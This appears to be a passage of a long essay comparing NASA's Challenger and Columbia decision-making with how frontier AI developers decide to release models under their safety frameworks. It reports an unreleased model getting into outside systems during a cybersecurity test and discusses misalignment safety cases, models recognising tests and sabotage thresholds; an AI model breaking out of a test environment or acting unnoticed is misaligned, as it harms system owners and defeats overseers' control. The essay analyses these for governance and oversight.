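Tufte also corrected a mistake about the Commission's plot of the seven damaged flights. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley wrote that the plot had played an important part in the discussion before the launch, and statistics textbooks have repeated this claim. According to Tufte, two members of the Commission's staff drew it after the accident to illustrate the poor reasoning in that discussion, and it was not among the 13 charts. The participants had temperatures for only two of the seven flights, so they had not overlooked a pattern across all seven.

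In *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*, Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues (2002) reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they did not have the temperatures. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the information the engineers might need to find the cause of the damage, including the air temperature at each launch, but they received none of it. Even with those figures, they would have had to calculate the rings' temperature from the weather over the preceding days, since a booster that has stood in the cold warms up slowly. When 51-C launched, the air was 64 °F but the rings were only 53 °F.

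In their reply, Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong effect. His score combines erosion, heating and blow-by, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. Comparing the two flights was useful for judging that risk. The grease on 61-A was light grey over arcs of 30 and 40 degrees, while on 51-C it was black over much longer arcs. The engineers saw that more gas had got past the ring on 51-C, the colder flight, and their rubber tests explained why. Robison and colleagues concede that two cases make a weak argument, and say the engineers relied mainly on the simpler rule of not flying outside the conditions in which the shuttle had already flown.

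They also offer an explanation for the 53 °F limit. By their account, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying. Having lost that argument, they asked for a limit at the coldest temperature NASA had already accepted. If so, the limit does less than Vaughan thought to show that the engineers had themselves come to accept the damage. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct many years later, but his memo of July 1985 fits this account.

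Another of their charges is doubtful. They say Tufte mixed two kinds of temperature, using ring temperatures for 51-C and 61-A and air temperatures for all the other flights. But his figures match those the Commission plotted as calculated joint temperatures, and the National Research Council's committee also listed them as joint temperatures. Tufte didn't make this mistake unless both bodies mislabelled the figures.

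The point about missing data is much stronger. Lighthall argued that, months before the launch, both Thiokol and NASA had flight data from which simple analyses could have quantified the danger. That can be true even if the engineers had asked for the data and been ignored, because an organisation can hold figures that never reach the people who need them. Wiley Bunn's admission that his office at Marshall had never put its O-ring figures together also supports his argument. Tufte blames the engineers for a chart they drew in a few hours, but the 24 temperatures should have been collected during the preceding year.

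Lighthall also faulted engineers' training, which taught them to analyse problems within their own specialities but gave them too little practice in combining evidence across fields. This may explain why nobody at either organisation saw a need for the missing flights, but not why a request for them went unanswered.

Tufte's chart might not have stopped the launch. It would have made it hard to keep claiming that the data were inconclusive about temperature, but it shows damage, and Marshall's managers had been accepting damage for years. Someone who trusted the backup ring could have expected a badly eroded primary ring after seeing the chart and still voted to fly. To change that person's mind, the engineers would have needed an estimate of the chance that both rings would fail.

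### Feynman and the odds of losing a shuttle

People at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, according to Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), which the Commission printed as Appendix F of its report. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

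He compared this with other rockets' record. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from stray rockets, had counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. Very careful parts selection and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could achieve 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

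NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. They wrote that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' figure differed so much from the engineers' judgement.

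Estimates for the main engines can be compared more closely. NASA's management estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail, while engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, so the split between engineers and managers was less clear than the famous pair of figures suggests. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

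Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so his guess amounted to about one surprise in 500 missions per engine, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

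Feynman objected to the use of "safety factor" in the O-ring analysis. The erosion on flight 51-C had gone a third of the way through the radius of the ring, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials said that this left a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry three times the expected load, to allow for weak material or an unusually heavy truck. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint well enough to know how deep the erosion might go next time.

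He also distrusted the formula Thiokol used to predict erosion. It assumed that the amount of rubber lost depended on the heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent chosen to best fit tests on a similar material. Some of those test results were twice the fitted value and others were half. A ring could therefore easily lose twice as much rubber as predicted, even if every other part of the calculation was right.

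Feynman compared the managers' reliance on past safe flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79 per cent if the true risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 99.98 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000. The run of successes was likely either way, so it could hardly show which side was right.

The damage to returning shuttles was better evidence of the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, almost every flight should have been trouble-free. Instead, shuttles were coming back with signs of trouble and near failures, as would be expected if the risk was closer to 1 in 100. Feynman concluded that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

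Feynman's account of the engines also helps with the problem of hindsight, because the engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight and he still found that the standards for them had slipped. The original rule seems to have been that NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failure. NASA stopped testing whole engines this way and applied the rule to individual components, such as turbine blades, so it had to decide what counted as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure, since otherwise doubling the running time would not provide a real safety margin. This suggests that the drift Vaughan later described extended beyond the part that caused the disaster.

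NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, and the record is compatible with anything from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20. The risk also changed over time, because NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger. The new joint played no part in the loss of Columbia.

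## Columbia: what the second accident board found

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external tank and struck the orbiter's left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. Engineers tried to work out how bad the damage was during the 16 days Columbia was in orbit. When the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage the foam had caused, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

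A 13-member board under retired admiral Harold Gehman investigated for seven months, according to Spaceflight Now. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) starts from two questions that could equally have been about Challenger: why NASA had kept flying with a known defect, and why managers had decided that this instance of it was safe when their engineers were worried.

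### How falling foam became a maintenance problem

The foam kept ice from forming on a tank full of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. NASA's specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, because the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter's underside were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that workers had to replace 300. Debris hit the orbiter on every later flight too.

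Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, which workers shaped by hand around a fitting between the tank and the orbiter. The first known loss from this ramp was on STS-7 in June 1983. NASA classed it as an in-flight anomaly, so someone had to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. The orbiter project repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing in the review papers about stopping the foam from coming off.

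By 1990 NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning work for the repair crews between flights. In 1992 a piece of foam measuring 26 by 10 inches came off the ramp. Two offices closed the anomaly with contradictory labels, one as an "accepted flight risk" and the other as "not a flight or safety issue". From 1993 engineers also closed foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience.

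NASA had taken debris more seriously in December 1988, when material from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis. On the second day of the flight, controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the commander later said that hot gas might otherwise have burned through.

### The review before STS-113

On 7 October 2002, during the launch of STS-112, a 240-cubic-inch piece of the ramp tore a gouge three inches deep in the insulation of a booster attachment ring. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause. This was a lower status, which NASA had never before given to a known ramp loss. The answer was due on 5 December, although the next flight, STS-113, was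 scheduled for 10 November. NASA then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight, STS-107.

At the STS-113 flight readiness review on 31 October, the tank project argued that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the probability of another foam loss was no higher or lower than before. The Board found that the design had changed, and pointed out that an unchanged probability could just as well mean that the next loss was as likely as ever.

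The headquarters safety office estimated for the review that the foam had a 99 per cent chance of staying on. It reached that figure by starting its count after three earlier losses and treating both ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right ramp do so. The Board counted seven losses on the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, or about one in ten. NASA found two of the seven only after the Board asked it to go back through the film.

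NASA's head of safety questioned the tank project's case, and the meeting changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". The new label was more accurate, but nobody changed the tank. Managers signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness and STS-113 flew. Programme rules did not require Columbia's own review to discuss an issue classed only as an action, and the review's documents do not mention the STS-112 strike.

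### A deadline in February 2004

The Board thought the schedule helped to explain this leniency. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA was trying to regain the trust of the White House and Congress by launching a station section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. In late summer 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December the programme managers expected to be one to two months late, even with work over the holidays and a third shift.

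Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, while the workforce described a good deal of it. The Board believed the workforce but found only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" decisions, including those about STS-112.

The evidence that managers were thinking about the schedule is stronger here than for Challenger's seals. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team for Columbia's flight, was also due to help manage the next flight, STS-114. Most of her questions about the foam strike concerned whether NASA could still justify launching STS-114 on time. In an email she called the rationale for flying STS-113 "lousy", although she had attended the review for that flight and not challenged it.

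### Three requests for a picture

Photo analysts noticed the strike the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, for military pictures of the wing in orbit. On 21 January a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle integration, to ask how to get such pictures. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team analysing the strike, emailed his own engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

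Austin and Hale both contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment. Ham had not authorised this. On 22 January she asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. NASA withdrew Hale's request within 90 minutes of making it. Managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but the Board found that nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp they could be.

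Rocha's team then heard that it would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. When investigators asked what that meant, most members shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the pictures it needed to assess the damage. The Board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof, as in 1986. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

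Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris would cut into a tile. Tests had validated it for pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tile's dense bottom layer.

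The front edge of the wing had carbon panels instead of tiles. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, predicted that debris would penetrate the panels at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam was too light to get through. They had no tests with a piece of foam close to this size to support either judgement.

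On the night of 23 January, a flight director told the crew by email that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The next day, so many engineers came to hear the team's results that they lined the hallway outside. The team stressed how uncertain its analysis was, but concluded that it showed no danger to the flight. An hour later, a manager summarised the results for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but nobody asked a technical question about it, and the official minutes left out the strike.

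Ham had told her team that there was not much they could do about damage. After the accident, NASA studied at the Board's request whether the crew could have been saved. It found that the crew could have lasted until 15 February by resting and saving supplies, and that Atlantis could have been ready to rescue them by 10 February. The plan depended on a nearly flawless launch campaign, and it would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam.

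It also required definite proof of the damage before 22 January, the day NASA withdrew the request. Page had asked early enough for that, but Rocha asked four days later, which was almost certainly too late.

### The Board's comparison with Challenger

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted Chapter 8 of its report to these echoes.

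| Point of comparison | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the design | Gas eroded O-rings that it should never have reached | Foam hit an orbiter that debris should never have hit |
| Late warning | Blow-by after the cold spell of January 1985 | The STS-112 strike of October 2002 |
| How NASA read the warning | Unlikely to recur | Unlikely to recur |
| Repair | Engineers worked on a new joint while flights continued | The tank project's answer was due after two more flights |
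| Managers' response to new concerns | Mulloy cited the rationale for earlier flights | Ham cited the rationale for earlier flights |
| Burden of proof | Engineers had to show that the cold was dangerous | Engineers had to show that the strike was dangerous |
| Contractor's analysis | NASA accepted Thiokol's reversal | NASA accepted Boeing's use of Crater |
| Final call for comments | Nobody spoke | Nobody spoke |
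| Safety staff | Absent from the teleconference | Present at the meetings, but passive |

The Board concluded that the two accidents had the same organisational causes, including the tight budgets and production pressure that Vaughan had described. In both cases engineers had to argue against risk assessments that readiness reviews had already approved.

Some of the Board's parallels with Challenger are unsound. The Board wrote that NASA had downgraded the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R before Challenger, but in 1982 NASA changed it from 1R to 1. The Board also said that the programme had no good data on how cold affected O-ring resilience, which undervalues Thiokol's 1985 bench tests.

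Challenger's managers could safely have waited for warmer weather in January 1986. When Columbia's managers were deciding in January 2003 whether to have the shuttle photographed, it was already damaged and in orbit. Refusing a photograph probably felt much less dangerous than launching against advice.

Thiokol's engineers had made a formal recommendation, which their own managers overruled, but nobody made a comparable one about Columbia. The requests for pictures got lost between offices, and Rocha's team did not realise that Ham's refusal was largely a response to someone else's request. The team then reported that it saw no threat to the flight, and Rocha accepted the last part of the analysis on 26 January. Ham therefore received a conclusion that agreed with her own view and, unlike Mulloy, had no opposing recommendation to argue against.

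Thiokol's engineers had one evening to confer, while Columbia's had days and exchanged ideas freely across several NASA centres. Haste therefore can't explain why the Columbia discussion failed. The Board blamed a lack of structure. Programme rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days, and no manager took charge of the Debris Assessment Team.

### Which explanation of Challenger fits Columbia

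Vaughan's normalization of deviance fits the history of the foam even better than that of the O-rings. Boisjoly and Ebeling never accepted the O-ring damage, but the Board found no similar series of memos raising concerns about foam before Columbia's last flight. In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan suggests this was because NASA had expected some tile damage and budgeted for the repairs, so foam looked like a maintenance matter from the first flight.

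The Board's endorsement of Vaughan's theory is not independent support, because she worked on its staff and, according to *NASA Cultures*, largely wrote Chapter 8. The stronger evidence is the sequence of classifications in NASA's own records, which anyone can check without accepting her theory. The Board also followed her in rejecting Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows that the next shot may kill.

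The Rogers Commission's explanation, that warnings did not reach the people deciding, only partly fits Columbia. The team's results were reported with less uncertainty as they moved up to managers, and Ham never received a request for pictures from the team. But she and Dittemore knew about the foam strike within a day. On 22 January she asked Austin whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. He answered "NO" and warned that foam damage could lead to structural failure on re-entry. Moore and Aldrich had received no such message before Challenger's launch.

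Good evidence also supports the third explanation, poor analysis of data. NASA had not tracked trends in foam loss, and it had never tested what ramp foam would do to the front edge of a wing. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure was about one in 1,000 per flight, and that debris accounted for about 40 per cent of that risk. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it.

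The most useful evidence in 2003 would have been a photograph that nobody took, whereas in 1986 the useful figures existed but nobody had assembled them. Managers saw little reason to take the photograph because they already believed that foam was harmless, so on this point accepting foam strikes as normal led to the failure of analysis.

### Why the reforms after Challenger had not lasted

NASA had never fully carried out one of the Rogers Commission's most important reforms, an independent safety office. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of the new office had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. Safety offices at the centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. The General Accounting Office pointed this out in 1990 and suggested central funding, but NASA did not introduce it.

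Other safeguards gradually weakened. In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. NASA dropped tens of thousands of government inspection points and lost many of its own safety experts. Managers assumed the contractor would take over the safety work, so they thought NASA could cut staff without making flights less safe. In 1999 an independent team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk, the same habit that Feynman had criticised in 1986.

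The shuttle flew 87 missions safely between the accidents, which made all this easier to accept. The Board thought the reforms had also added to the confidence, because people believed that so many new procedures must have made the system safe. The readiness review still relied on analysis from lower levels of the organization, and the Board thought that requiring everyone to sign left no one accountable.

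This answer is persuasive about independence, since NASA never funded it. It is less conclusive about the other reforms, and Vaughan conceded that some of them may have prevented mistakes.

### What the Board recommended

The Board called for an independent technical engineering authority, staffed by engineers outside the programme's chain of command and budget. They would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide whether to grant waivers. A manager who wanted to keep flying with a tank that shed foam would have to persuade engineers who had no launch date to meet.

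The headquarters safety office had lacked authority and separate funding since 1986, and the Board returned to this problem. It wanted an independent safety body that could stop flight preparations or intervene when something went wrong after launch. A 2002 task force had proposed giving such a body one of three "keys" to the Certificate of Flight Readiness, with NASA and the contractor holding the other two. The Board thought the proposal was imperfect but agreed with its purpose.

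The recommendation on integration concerned hazards that cross from one part of the shuttle to another. The tank project was responsible for the foam, but the foam could damage the orbiter. NASA had an integration office for such cases, but nobody updated the office's hazard report on debris after STS-112. The Board thought a stronger office would probably have insisted on an update, which would have required engineers to examine why the foam came off and what it could do to the orbiter.

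The Board also told NASA to match the flight schedule to its resources and to train the Mission Management Team for emergencies in orbit that involve uncertain evidence. It called for crews to have a way to inspect and repair the heat shield in space. It also told NASA to arrange for the government's imaging agency to photograph every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement, so that engineers would no longer have to prove a mandatory need for a picture.

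## How frontier AI developers decide to release a model

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to decide on waivers. An AI company mostly decides by itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Each large developer explains how it decides in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a framework by 2025.

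### The rules at three companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its framework most often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- The model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
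- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

For a model past the first threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. It used to tie each future threshold to a fixed list of controls, but now says that a developer should make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

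Anthropic's own experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether the company's plans may go ahead. Afterwards they send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic publishes the report with redactions.

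Anthropic can release a new model without waiting for its next Risk Report. If it considers the model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. It can include this in the model's system card (a technical report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards).

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI says it does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

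OpenAI staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and OpenAI publishes its findings with each major model. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the company never states how sure it must be that the safeguards work. In May 2026, OpenAI added a document on its legal duties in California and the European Union but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

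Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) likewise defines levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached such a level could be generally released only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and describes the framework as still dependent on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to anyone outside.

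### One release: Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its most capable public model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The assessment behind the release had started with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering its models up to 15 July. The chapter on misalignment, the problem of models acting on aims their developers did not intend, is a safety case built from eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting without being noticed, and that its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about. The chapter also discusses how the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review of the assessment by Claude.

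Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

In the system card for the November release, Anthropic assessed only how the risk from misalignment had changed since its earlier assessment, and kept the rating at "low". NASA's reviewers take the same shortcut when they concentrate on what has changed since the last certification. It works only if the earlier assessment was sound. On 24 July, in the *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, it published the higher rating.

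The tests for biological weapons produced numerical results, but none was decisive. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the system card and quotes its account of an exercise in which experts used the model on research problems. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants working on it said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at telling which ideas were new.

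Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. NASA's reviewers have no numerical threshold for acceptable risk either, but they have written requirements for individual parts, so an outsider can at least see when a part fails one.

He disputed the decision on automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, close to a doubling, and possibly as much as 3. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns the speed of progress, which can rise by less than researchers' productivity. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it compares this speed with past speeds. If progress would have slowed without AI, and AI merely keeps it steady, the model has not crossed the threshold, however much of the work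 AI does.

Anthropic defines the threshold this way because it is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend gives less cause to expect. But the company rewrote the definition in April and again in July 2026, while its models were getting closer to automating research. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Vaughan's history of the O-rings gives reviewers cause to look for limits that engineers revise as the evidence approaches them. Anthropic did at least publish each revision with a date and a stated reason.

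A finding that the model had crossed this threshold would have required Anthropic to let at least one outside reviewer see and comment on the full version of the next Risk Report if the public version left out important information.

The last step was to decide who could use the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos, which lacks those safeguards, must apply through a verification programme.

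### NASA's steps and the developers' steps

The table compares NASA's shuttle rules after the Challenger reforms with those of the two AI companies that describe their decision chains in most detail.

| | NASA shuttle after 1986 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | Contractors and project managers, each for their own part | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards |
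| Who reviews | Senior managers at several levels, with safety staff present | Colleagues, and sometimes outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who signs | Project managers and contractors sign; a headquarters official approves the launch | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| What counts as an open item | Unfinished work, an unexplained anomaly or an unmet requirement | A threshold crossed without a strong argument that the risk is contained | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards |
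| Who may waive it | Programme director, for launch constraints | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and trust must also approve | Company leadership |

The row on open items matters most. A shuttle part that failed a requirement could fly only if somebody signed a waiver, which left a record for later reviewers. At an AI company, the dispute is usually about whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the executives decide that it has not, nobody has to sign a waiver.

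Anthropic's rule for one kind of exception is stricter than the rule Mulloy worked under when he waived his own launch constraint. If the company wants to go ahead despite a high risk, mainly because rival models would create much of that risk anyway, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need the explicit agreement of the board and the trust.

### Shorter tests and promises that depend on rivals

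In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that testers had often worked on earlier versions of a model than the one the company released. OpenAI attributed the shorter tests partly to automation. This is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation does not help with a danger that people find only after weeks of trying things out. Testing earlier versions is also hard to reconcile with NASA's practice for crewed flights, where the certificate covers the actual vehicle. If a company keeps training a model after the tests, the results may no longer describe it.

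In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying the shorter one had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. The delay did little harm and the explanation makes sense, but the company relaxed the rule after missing the deadline.

Competition has also changed what the companies promise. In the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

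Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral commitment (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required a pause if Anthropic could not put those measures in place in time.

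Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would determine how fast the field moves, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

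In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when the temptation to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it does not commit to one.

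The effect of competition on Anthropic's policy is better documented than most of the schedule pressure on Challenger, because the company itself gives competition as the reason for the change. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The new policy shows that competition weakened a promise, but it doesn't show whether any model has been released too early as a result.

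### Models that developers held back

Developers have also kept finished models from most of their customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco were among the partners, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Anthropic said models of this class presented significant risks, and that it would offer similar capabilities to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

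Anthropic followed with a general release in June, Claude Fable 5, which passes potentially dangerous requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September and with the 5.2 models in November. The release gate therefore delayed a product by about two months, and it still prevents most customers from using the unrestricted version.

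Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time because of US government directives (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*), so we can learn little from the withdrawal about how the company itself decides to release a model.

The August Risk Report disclosed another unreleased model, "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic may be showing restraint, but a company can also withhold a model because it costs too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, since staff may give it access to the systems they use to build the next one. Anthropic has a separate review for models it is about to use internally.

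OpenAI took precautions during the development of its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which it had not yet released. It announced this the day after reaching that conclusion, without waiting for proof that Astra had those capabilities.

Eleven days later OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening its controls and preparing a new version of its framework. OpenAI has since released Astra models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

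These cases suggest that the frameworks do sometimes restrain developers. They mostly concern misuse in biology and cybersecurity, where a company can block certain requests and still sell the model for other uses. Blocking requests would not resolve doubts about a model's own aims, because a misaligned model could cause trouble during ordinary work.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic discloses much that it could have withheld. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports but came to value them, on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst. Readers of the public version have to make the same assumption, because Anthropic may redact trade secrets, legally protected material and anything that could help an attacker, though it must say where it has done so. Its policy requires it to send internal criticism of the report to the board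 and the trust, but does not require it to publish that criticism.

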